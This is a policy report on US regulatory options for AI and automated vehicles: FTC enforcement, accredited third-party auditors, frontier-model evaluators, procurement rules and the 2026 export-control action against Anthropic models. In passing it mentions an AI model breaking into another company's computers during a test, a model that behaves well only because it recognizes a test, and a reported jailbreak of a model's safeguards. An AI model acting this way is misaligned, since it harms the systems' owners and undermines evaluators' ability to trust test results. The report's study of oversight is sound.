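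Smart Cities Dive reports that under the draft a House subcommittee discussed in January, the manufacturer would submit the safety case to NHTSA but could certify it without outside review. Investigators would get a written account of what the company had tested and assumed, which they currently have to request after something goes wrong, but they would not get an independent evaluation. The draft would also stop states from regulating automated vehicles that had a safety case on file, with a possible exception for rules on vehicles already in use. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about such a broad assertion of federal authority.

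The subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10, according to Congress Docket, and the bill had not advanced further by June. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) reports that the vote split along party lines and that the bill sets a September 2027 deadline for new federal standards.

Trucks may get a safety case requirement through the BUILD America 250 Act, the House's large highway bill. Its framework for automated commercial vehicles that cross state lines includes a safety case, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026) reported that the Senate was still writing its own highway bill in mid-June, with a deadline of September 30. No federal safety case requirement appears to have become law by early December 2026.

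### What the FTC can do

NHTSA's powers cover only vehicles and their equipment. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce generally, so the FTC's powers cover most of the economy, though not banks. The FTC is therefore one of the few agencies that can act against a chatbot developer without a new law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising for overseeing the most capable models, but concludes that existing law cannot support a full licensing system.

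A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The words "likely to cause" allow the FTC to act before anyone gets hurt, whereas private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have suffered a concrete injury (Sharma and Rozenshtein 2024, *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*).

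The FTC also expects companies to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than chance. But a company that makes no claim about accuracy needs no evidence for it, which gives companies a reason to be vague, much as FDA's reliance on intended use does.

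The FTC has two main ways to make companies hand over information. A civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, can require documents or testimony in an investigation. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it suspects none of them of breaking the law. Both can help the FTC obtain results from tests a company has already run, but neither gives it a general power to order new tests.

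### The Rite Aid order

A settlement with the FTC can impose much more specific duties on a company. From 2012 to 2020, the drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier crimes such as shoplifting. The FTC's December 2023 complaint alleged that Rite Aid neither asked about the system's accuracy nor tested it before using the system, and that many of the pictures in its database were poor-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones.

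The system produced thousands of false matches. One person's entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 stores. Staff followed, searched or accused customers who had done nothing wrong, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely at stores in largely Black or Asian areas than in largely white ones.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The order bans it from using facial recognition for security for five years and requires it to delete the pictures and any algorithms it developed from them. Before it uses a similar system later, it must assess the risks and test the system's accuracy. It must shut the system down if it cannot control the risks. It must also tell people when it adds them to the system's database and when it takes action against them because of a match.

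Rite Aid must also pay an outside assessor to review its data security every two years. FTC orders often require such reviews for 20 years. This independent evaluation covers data security, but Rite Aid itself would test whether the system recognizes faces correctly. Under Goodman's recommendation for high-risk AI, an outsider would run that test too.

The order came more than three years after Rite Aid had switched the system off, and the company closed its last stores in 2025. The order is probably most useful as a warning to other retailers. It does not bind them, but it shows what the FTC considers reasonable testing.

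### Why a first violation is often cheap

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025, from a company that breaks an existing order or certain rules, such as those on children's privacy. It can also seek them for conduct that the company knew the FTC had found unlawful in an earlier case. Often none of these conditions will apply when a developer's product fails in a new way.

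Until 2021 the FTC could ask a federal court to order refunds, and it had returned about $11.2 billion to consumers that way in five years. In April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency relied on allowed courts to stop a practice but not to order repayment. The FTC can still recover money for violations of certain rules. In other cases, it normally has to win a proceeding within the agency and then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That test may well cover a fraudster but probably not a developer that honestly believed in a badly tested product.

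Writing a rule in advance would let the FTC seek fines, but Congress requires extra steps for the agency's consumer protection rules, including evidence that the practice is widespread, so writing one can take years. Sharma and Rozenshtein also warn of tight budgets, competition with technology companies for experts, and changes of political leadership. In December 2025, after one such change, the FTC responded to the Trump administration's AI plan by setting aside its own year-old order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews.

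### The inquiries into AI companies

In September 2025 the FTC used its study power to question Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, and how they made money from user engagement. OpenAI and Character Technologies said they would work with the agency, while Meta declined to comment.

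The 2026 investigation is more adversarial. The FTC began it in the summer and later confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It sent the demands on October 14, each more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can compare a developer's safety claims with what the developer knew.

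On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It also said it expected to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny.

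A design change would be a substantial result for an agency with no power to approve models. The FTC would first have to show that a practice was deceptive or unfair, or persuade the companies to settle. Unfairness is the harder of the two to show for safety incidents, because the legal test concerns injury to consumers. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, its developer may have been careless without injuring or misleading its own customers.

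### Acting before or after release

The strongest practical argument for waiting until after release is that some evidence comes only from real use, so no agency could demand it before letting any cars on the road. About 1.2 people die in US traffic per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a driverless fleet is no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars would take almost two and a half years to cover that at their 2025 pace, and a major software change might make the earlier miles a poor guide to the new version.

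Regulating after release is also cheaper for companies and lets them correct mistakes quickly. Waymo replaced the software in about 3,000 cars in less than two weeks. If Waymo had needed federal approval for each version, the faulty release might never have gone out, but the correction could have waited months behind other companies' updates. If driverless cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, a slow approval process would also lead to more deaths, though no one could identify which deaths the delay caused.

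These arguments are weaker for faults that a simple test could find. Cars routinely encounter stopped school buses, so a developer can test in simulation or on a closed track whether its car will wait, without first driving 250 million miles. NHTSA's planned tests of "behavioral competencies" could catch failures like this without delaying the search for rarer ones. Rite Aid could have used volunteers and a few cameras to find out in a week or two that its system often mistook one person for another.

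Acting after release also depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the product. Buses in Austin carry cameras, and a driverless car passing children makes the news. But a shopper followed around a store by a guard may never learn that a computer flagged them, which helps explain how Rite Aid's system could run for eight years. Chatbots are probably closer to the Rite Aid case, because people use them in private and may not realize that an answer was wrong.

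Congress requires laboratory tests of children's products before sale because a recall cannot undo an injury, but it has set no such requirement for driving software or chatbots. Some AI systems may also be impossible to recall. Waymo could update its whole fleet because it owned every car, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot update or withdraw the copies others have downloaded, even under an FTC order.

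## Private laboratories and auditors under government accreditation

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces the testing requirement for children's products, but private laboratories do the tests and the makers pay for them. Several other federal agencies have similar systems. The agency decides which laboratories or auditors are competent, and a company needs approval from one of them before it can sell its product or qualify for some benefit.

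Accrediting private laboratories and auditors lets the government require independent evaluation without a large testing staff of its own. However, these testers are paid by the companies they test, which can usually hire a different tester.

### From statute to certificate

A new Wi-Fi router goes through the whole process under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC):

1. Congress passes a statute. The Communications Act lets the FCC set limits for devices that could interfere with radio signals, and forbids companies to sell devices that break those limits.
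2. An accreditation body, often a private one, examines a laboratory. It checks the staff's training, the instruments and the test methods against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. If the laboratory passes, the FCC can recognize it.
3. The laboratory tests the router. It measures how much power the router transmits and on which frequencies, and writes a report.
4. A private certification body reviews the report and issues a certificate on the FCC's behalf. The router can now go on sale.
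5. The certification body later retests a sample of the products it has certified, and the FCC can ask the maker for a unit to test itself.
6. If a laboratory or certification body breaks the rules, the FCC can withdraw its recognition and stop accepting its work.

The FCC mostly reserves this process for devices that transmit on purpose. A company that makes computer monitors, which give off radio energy only as a by-product, can usually certify them itself.

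The FCC has recently made much more use of the last step. Its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) requires laboratories and certification bodies to disclose anyone who owns 5% or more of them, and withdraws recognition from those that give false information or are controlled by a prohibited owner. The FCC (2026) counted 23 laboratories that had lost recognition or failed to get it since then, all on national security grounds. A laboratory can therefore lose recognition because of its owner even if it tests routers accurately. An AI statute would also have to specify whom an evaluator must be independent of, because independence from the developer and independence from a foreign government require different checks.

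### Who picks the tester, who pays and who can overrule

| Scheme | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment | The maker | The maker | The FCC can set aside a certificate within 30 days, or revoke it later |
| Electrical equipment at work | The maker | The maker | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can withdraw a laboratory's recognition, but does not approve products |
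| Children's products | The maker or importer | The maker or importer | CPSC can seek a recall despite a certificate, and can stop accepting a laboratory's tests |
| Some 510(k) medical devices | The maker | The maker | FDA makes the final decision on every device |
| Health-record software | The developer | The developer | The federal health IT office can review software itself and end its certification |
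| Accounts of listed companies | Independent directors on the company's board | The company | A federal board inspects and disciplines auditors; the SEC can act against the company and the auditor |

OSHA generally requires employers to use electrical equipment that a recognized laboratory has approved. Manufacturers pay for the tests so that employers can buy their equipment. OSHA's early rules named two acceptable laboratories, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. A competitor sued, and in 1988 OSHA opened the program to any laboratory that could show it was competent and independent of the manufacturers. If a law named today's few AI evaluators, excluded competitors could object for the same reason.

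Congress required testing of children's products in 2008, after companies recalled millions of toys, many for lead paint. A manufacturer may use its own laboratory only if CPSC finds that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an outside one. Staff at such a laboratory must be able to tell CPSC confidentially if the company tries to influence a result. Boeing's in-house certification unit worked under similar commercial pressure and would have benefited from such a channel before the 737 MAX crashes.

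FDA keeps the most control over its outside reviewers. Congress has let device makers hire these reviewers since 1997, but the reviewers only recommend a decision. FDA often repeated the review, so device makers had much less reason to pay for one, and few used the program. An agency saves little work if it checks everything its outside reviewers do, but the less it checks, the more it has to trust them.

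### Health-record software and its AI rules

The program for health-record software is the only one in the table that has had rules written specifically for AI. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs it through private testers and certifiers. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors who use uncertified software can lose some Medicare money. By the time the AI rules came out, certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of doctors' offices, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

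From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how it was validated and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. These requirements gave hospitals information to check, but they did not require anyone outside the company to run the sepsis alert on patients' records to see if it worked.

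ONC removed both requirements in a rule it finalized on October 26, 2026. It had proposed dropping 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026) but ultimately dropped 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) puts the projected savings in compliance costs at $1.5 billion. The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and some parts take effect on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The AI requirements were therefore still formally in force in early December 2026, with a few weeks remaining.

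ONC could do this on its own because Congress had left the certification criteria to the agency. CPSC could not end laboratory tests for children's products on its own because the statute requires them.

### Company accounts and the inspection of auditors

US law has required listed companies to have outside auditors since the 1930s, but for decades the profession largely regulated itself. That ended after the energy company Enron, which had hidden huge debts, collapsed in 2001. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was sometimes auditing arrangements it had helped to design, and objecting to them could have cost it both fees.

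The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures are being audited, now hire the auditor and set its fee. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes bad audits. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of the board's work, so the board does not depend on fees that an audit firm could take elsewhere.

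The board's inspectors still found at least one point on which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a weak audit does not mean the accounts were false. Firms can also cheat on the inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams.

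Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to revoke accreditation. They also point to a gap between what the public expects from an audit and what it provides. Many people think a financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of serious errors. People would probably misread a certificate for an AI model in the same way, and the model's developer would have little reason to correct them.

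### A randomized trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company picks and pays its own auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire an approved private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new auditing rules and left the rest under the old ones.

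The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common fund, whatever the result.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that they were not real. Auditors had often charged less than proper measurements would have cost, so some had probably not taken any.

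Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the pollution limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, which makes it hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest firms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

The trial cannot show which of the four parts produced the results, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much as the common fund, since auditors knew the measurements could expose false reports. Gujarat's regulator also had less capacity than its American counterparts, and a US laboratory that invents results risks prosecution.

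Still, American evidence points the same way. In New York, drivers choose which licensed private garage tests their car's emissions. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars, and that garages lost customers when they failed their cars. In 2024 FDA warned device makers that some private laboratories had supplied copied or fabricated test data. FDA generally does not require accreditation for those laboratories, so this case is partly an argument for accreditation, but the New York garages were lenient even though they were licensed.

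### Who can evaluate frontier models

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The best-known private evaluators are small nonprofits. METR, which studies whether models can carry out long tasks and speed up AI research, had between 21 and 50 staff at the start of 2026, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart, a testing center in the Commerce Department, had far fewer resources. Some of the paper's contributors work for these evaluators and would gain from a legal requirement for audits, but they describe the field's present state unfavorably.

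Limited access restricts what these evaluators can find out. Most can only send a model questions and read its answers, as any paying customer can. Some developers have shown evaluators the model's written reasoning, or let them test a version without its usual safeguards. At the start of 2026, evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internal workings. They usually had a few weeks or less to test a model before release, and developers sometimes changed the model during the evaluation.

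METR's work at Anthropic later in 2026 went much further than earlier projects of this kind, in which Brundage and colleagues had known of only one staff interview. From August 12 to October 29, METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

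Anthropic still decided what the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that material had been cut, which is better than publishing nothing. But outsiders have to take METR's reasoning largely on trust, and no regulator had the right to read the full version.

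Voluntary evaluators can be critical of the companies that give them access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. However, a developer that dislikes such findings can choose another evaluator next time, or none. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and leaves the developers to judge when that is.

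*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pay into a common fund for evaluators, with the Frontier Model Forum organizing the first contributions. This resembles the fund in Gujarat, but it solves only part of the problem. METR already works without payment and needs developers to give it access. Plants in Gujarat could not turn away their assigned auditors, and an AI scheme would need a similar right of entry. The fund would also be more credible if someone other than the developers' own association ran it. Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy, because some risks may have only two or three competent evaluators in the world.

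### Standards and assurance levels

An accreditation body needs a written standard to assess evaluators against, and existing standards cover only part of the work of evaluating frontier models. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that a network of ten governments published in July, is the most directly useful. It tells outside evaluators to define what they want to measure, choose tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and check whether the questions were in the model's training data. If a second model grades the answers, the evaluator should compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Evaluators should also try hard to get the model's best performance, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look harmless.

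The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade automatically. It leaves out deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and how to interpret the results. These omissions include much of what a regulator would want to know about a frontier model. Other documents deal with some of them, but AI evaluators have no complete standard with a numerical limit, as laboratories that test radios do.

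Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much an outsider can rely on them. At level 1, the best current practice, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and mostly judges a particular system. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more confidential information and covers the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically feasible, so nobody could comply with a statute that required either one today.

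### Empty rituals or a new profession

Opponents of compulsory audits argue that under these conditions a legal requirement would produce paperwork and false comfort. Health-record software is a good example. To be certified, a program had to handle standard codes for prescription drugs. The Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks, a large vendor, had typed in only the 16 codes it knew the test would use, instead of making its software work with the full set. The software passed, and doctors used it for years. The company paid $155 million in 2017 to settle this and other claims, without admitting fault. A developer that trained its model on the questions in a required safety test would be doing much the same thing, perhaps without intending to.

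The history of toy testing also supports Goodman's reply that a requirement would bring more auditors into the field. In the 2008 law, Congress told CPSC to publish its accreditation criteria for one type of test at a time, and testing generally became mandatory 90 days after each publication. Many companies and laboratories were not ready, so CPSC postponed enforcement of several requirements, including the one for lead content, which it delayed until the end of 2011. Hundreds of laboratories around the world now qualify.

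In 2008, chemists already knew how to measure lead in a toy, but there were too few accredited laboratories. A guaranteed market supplied them. For frontier models, a shortage of evaluators may be easier to fix than a shortage of reliable methods. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year, so even 40 studies of that size a year, four for each of ten developers, would need fewer than 25 people. A requirement would do less to produce a reliable way of telling whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, because researchers still have to invent one and a statutory deadline cannot guarantee that they will.

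The two sides are therefore partly discussing different tasks. Auditors could already check whether a developer ran the tests it says it ran and whether its published summary matches the full results. Conventional security audits are also mature, and some leading developers already buy them, but methods for AI-specific threats, such as theft of a model's weights, are much less developed. Congress could require the checks that work now and add others as methods improve, much as CPSC phased in its tests. Several 2026 bills would license private evaluators for frontier developers, and their value will depend a good deal on whether they allow checks to be phased in this way.

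Regulators would also need a way to catch bad auditors, as the engineers did in Gujarat by repeating the measurements. They could plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether an evaluator finds it. This would reveal little about the evaluator's ability to find faults nobody has thought of, but an evaluator that regularly missed planted faults could lose its accreditation before a developer came to rely on its leniency.

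## What the executive branch can do about general-purpose models without a new law

The executive branch sets the terms on which it buys AI, so it can require tests by contract that no agency has the power to require by rule. It can also use national-security laws, most of which Congress wrote for factories, weapons and foreign trade, and it can ask developers for agreements that they may in principle refuse. In 2026 the Trump administration combined such requests with the threat of export controls, and the result has come close to a requirement that the most capable models get government approval before release.

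### Buying AI for the government

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo on agencies' own use of AI. Its one risk category, "high-impact AI", covers uses in which the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that certain uses, such as identifying criminal suspects or diagnosing patients, are high-impact unless the agency determines otherwise.

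The category depends on the use and not on the model. An agency that has a chatbot summarize meetings owes no special testing. If it relies on the same chatbot to decide who gets disability payments, it must do several things:

- Test the system before using it, under conditions close to real ones.
- Write an assessment of its likely effects, including a review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop it.
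- Monitor the system in use, train the people who run it, and make sure a person can step in.
- Give the people it affects a way to appeal.

Vendors often don't share their code and data. The agency can then send the model questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The first method is a modest form of independent evaluation, since the agency did not build the model. The second relies on the vendor to report honestly. With either method, the agency is a customer that has usually already decided it wants the product.

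An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing, on the grounds that meeting it would increase overall risk or hinder critical operations unacceptably. The officer must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small pilot projects can also be exempt from the requirements, and the memo does not cover national security systems.

Agencies complied poorly with the Biden administration's similar memo, which gave them until December 2024 to meet its requirements. Their inventories for that year listed more than 2,100 uses of AI, about 350 of which affected rights or safety. OMB extended the deadline by up to a year for roughly 200 of those, more than half of the uses that most needed testing. The 2025 memo then replaced the old one and moved the deadline to April 2026. OMB relies on reports from the agencies' chief AI officers rather than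 testing the systems itself, and those officers are also responsible for getting their agencies to use more AI.

Agencies mostly use general-purpose models as cloud services, which must go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. FedRAMP has three main levels, based on whether a security failure would do limited, serious or severe harm. Under its long-standing process, the provider hires an accredited outside assessor, who checks about 150 security controls at the lowest level and more than 400 at the highest, and tries to break into the service. The agency then decides whether to authorize it.

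That is a working federal system of risk categories and accredited evaluation, and it already covers some of the best-known AI models. But the assessor's job is to check whether an intruder could reach the agency's data, not whether the model invents facts or helps people write malicious software.

A president could ask more of federal contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey of existing powers suggested a standard contract clause that would bar suppliers from releasing any sufficiently advanced model until someone had reviewed it and found it safe. Courts generally require only that a purchasing condition have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient buying, which the survey called a lenient standard. That may have been too optimistic, because several appeals courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors. Conditions on grants are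 even harder to impose, because the power to attach them belongs mainly to Congress.

The executive branch already sets conditions on the output of the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and in December OMB told them how to write these requirements into contracts.

A developer can avoid all such conditions by giving up sales to the government. The Institute for Law & AI thought the government could partly close this gap by forbidding its contractors to do business with developers that refuse the conditions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how much pressure the government can apply. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical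 and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Trump ordered agencies to stop using its Claude models. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in the courts in June. Meanwhile, the company kept building more capable models and selling them to other customers.

### Collecting test results under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the Act. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defense several times. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to the military, including the AI industry in 1994.

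In October 2023, Biden used the power in a new way when he issued Executive Order 14110, which directed Commerce to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe how they trained the models, say who held the weights and how they were protected, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Commerce was collecting reports by January 29, 2024, but it published no details of what it required. In September 2024 it proposed a rule to require quarterly reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

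Some Republican officials and industry groups argued that the Act was about producing things, not restricting them. The Institute for Law & AI found that argument weak but thought the program unusual because it was to continue indefinitely, while earlier surveys had captured an industry at one moment. No company had sued by the time of the survey, so no court had ruled.

Even at its height, the program gave the government the developers' own results. It did not send in an outside tester.

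The revocation in January 2025 ended the reporting duty but could not repeal the statute behind it. Congress's last multi-year renewal of the statute, in 2019, ran to September 30, 2025, so any use of section 705 after that date depends on a later extension. Section 708 is one of the few parts that do not expire. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protects them from antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. Developers could use it to share safety research, or even to agree on a pace for larger training runs.

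Title I of the Defense Production Act could in theory do more. It lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defense, so he might try to reserve scarce chips for companies that meet safety conditions. The Institute for Law & AI considered this unlikely, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

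Export controls have gone furthest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to take two general-purpose models off the market.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies may not send abroad, or to certain countries, without a license. It can also notify a single company by letter that a particular transaction now needs a license. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without a public proposal or comments. BIS sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales to China and Russia.

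On June 12 Anthropic received such a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released days before. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic had presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access either model. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

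According to an Anthropic statement summarized in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had reviewed an Amazon analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those of other public models. Commerce did not have to settle that disagreement before it acted. It shut down a product worldwide in an afternoon with a secret letter, whereas a court struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's bird test because the agency had not explained itself well enough.

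The government then restored access to the models in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable, supposedly the safer of the two, remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It had been unavailable for 19 days.

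### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The June letter has some legal basis, but it is weak. Commerce cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in BIS's regulations, lets the agency send "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

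The second provision applies to a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public facts supported a fear of foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported capabilities, but calls a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented.

A harder problem is that Anthropic's technology did not obviously leave its computers. A Fable user in Canada types a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. Under BIS's rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress,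 the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

Commerce could answer that a model leaks through its replies. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese companies doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, yet the rules exclude finished programs from this kind of export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make a program count as a release of its source code, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat count as a release of the model. The comparison is a good one, but distilling a frontier model may be much easier than reconstructing source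 code, and a court that deferred to the government on national security might think the difference matters.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, in which a model's individual answers are the controlled technology when they contain information needed to make a controlled item. This theory would apply to a model that gives working instructions for a weapon, but it does not fit the June letter, which controlled the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers could help someone make.

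An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, which removed most of the practical reason for a court to decide the case. Such challenges are difficult anyway, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies. A challenger usually has to show that the agency had no such power at all or violated the Constitution.

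BIS could give later controls a stronger basis by publishing the technical features that make a model a concern. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category for items not yet on the control list, which BIS could use for this purpose. Developers would then know in advance which features could lead to controls.

Commerce's power would have two limits even if courts accepted all its claims. It applies only to foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. A developer that verified its users' status could keep serving citizens and permanent residents. The rules also generally do not cover software published for anyone to use. Once a developer has put a model's weights on the internet, a letter from Commerce comes too late, and forbidding publication in advance would face a First Amendment challenge, as controls on encryption software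 did in the 1990s.

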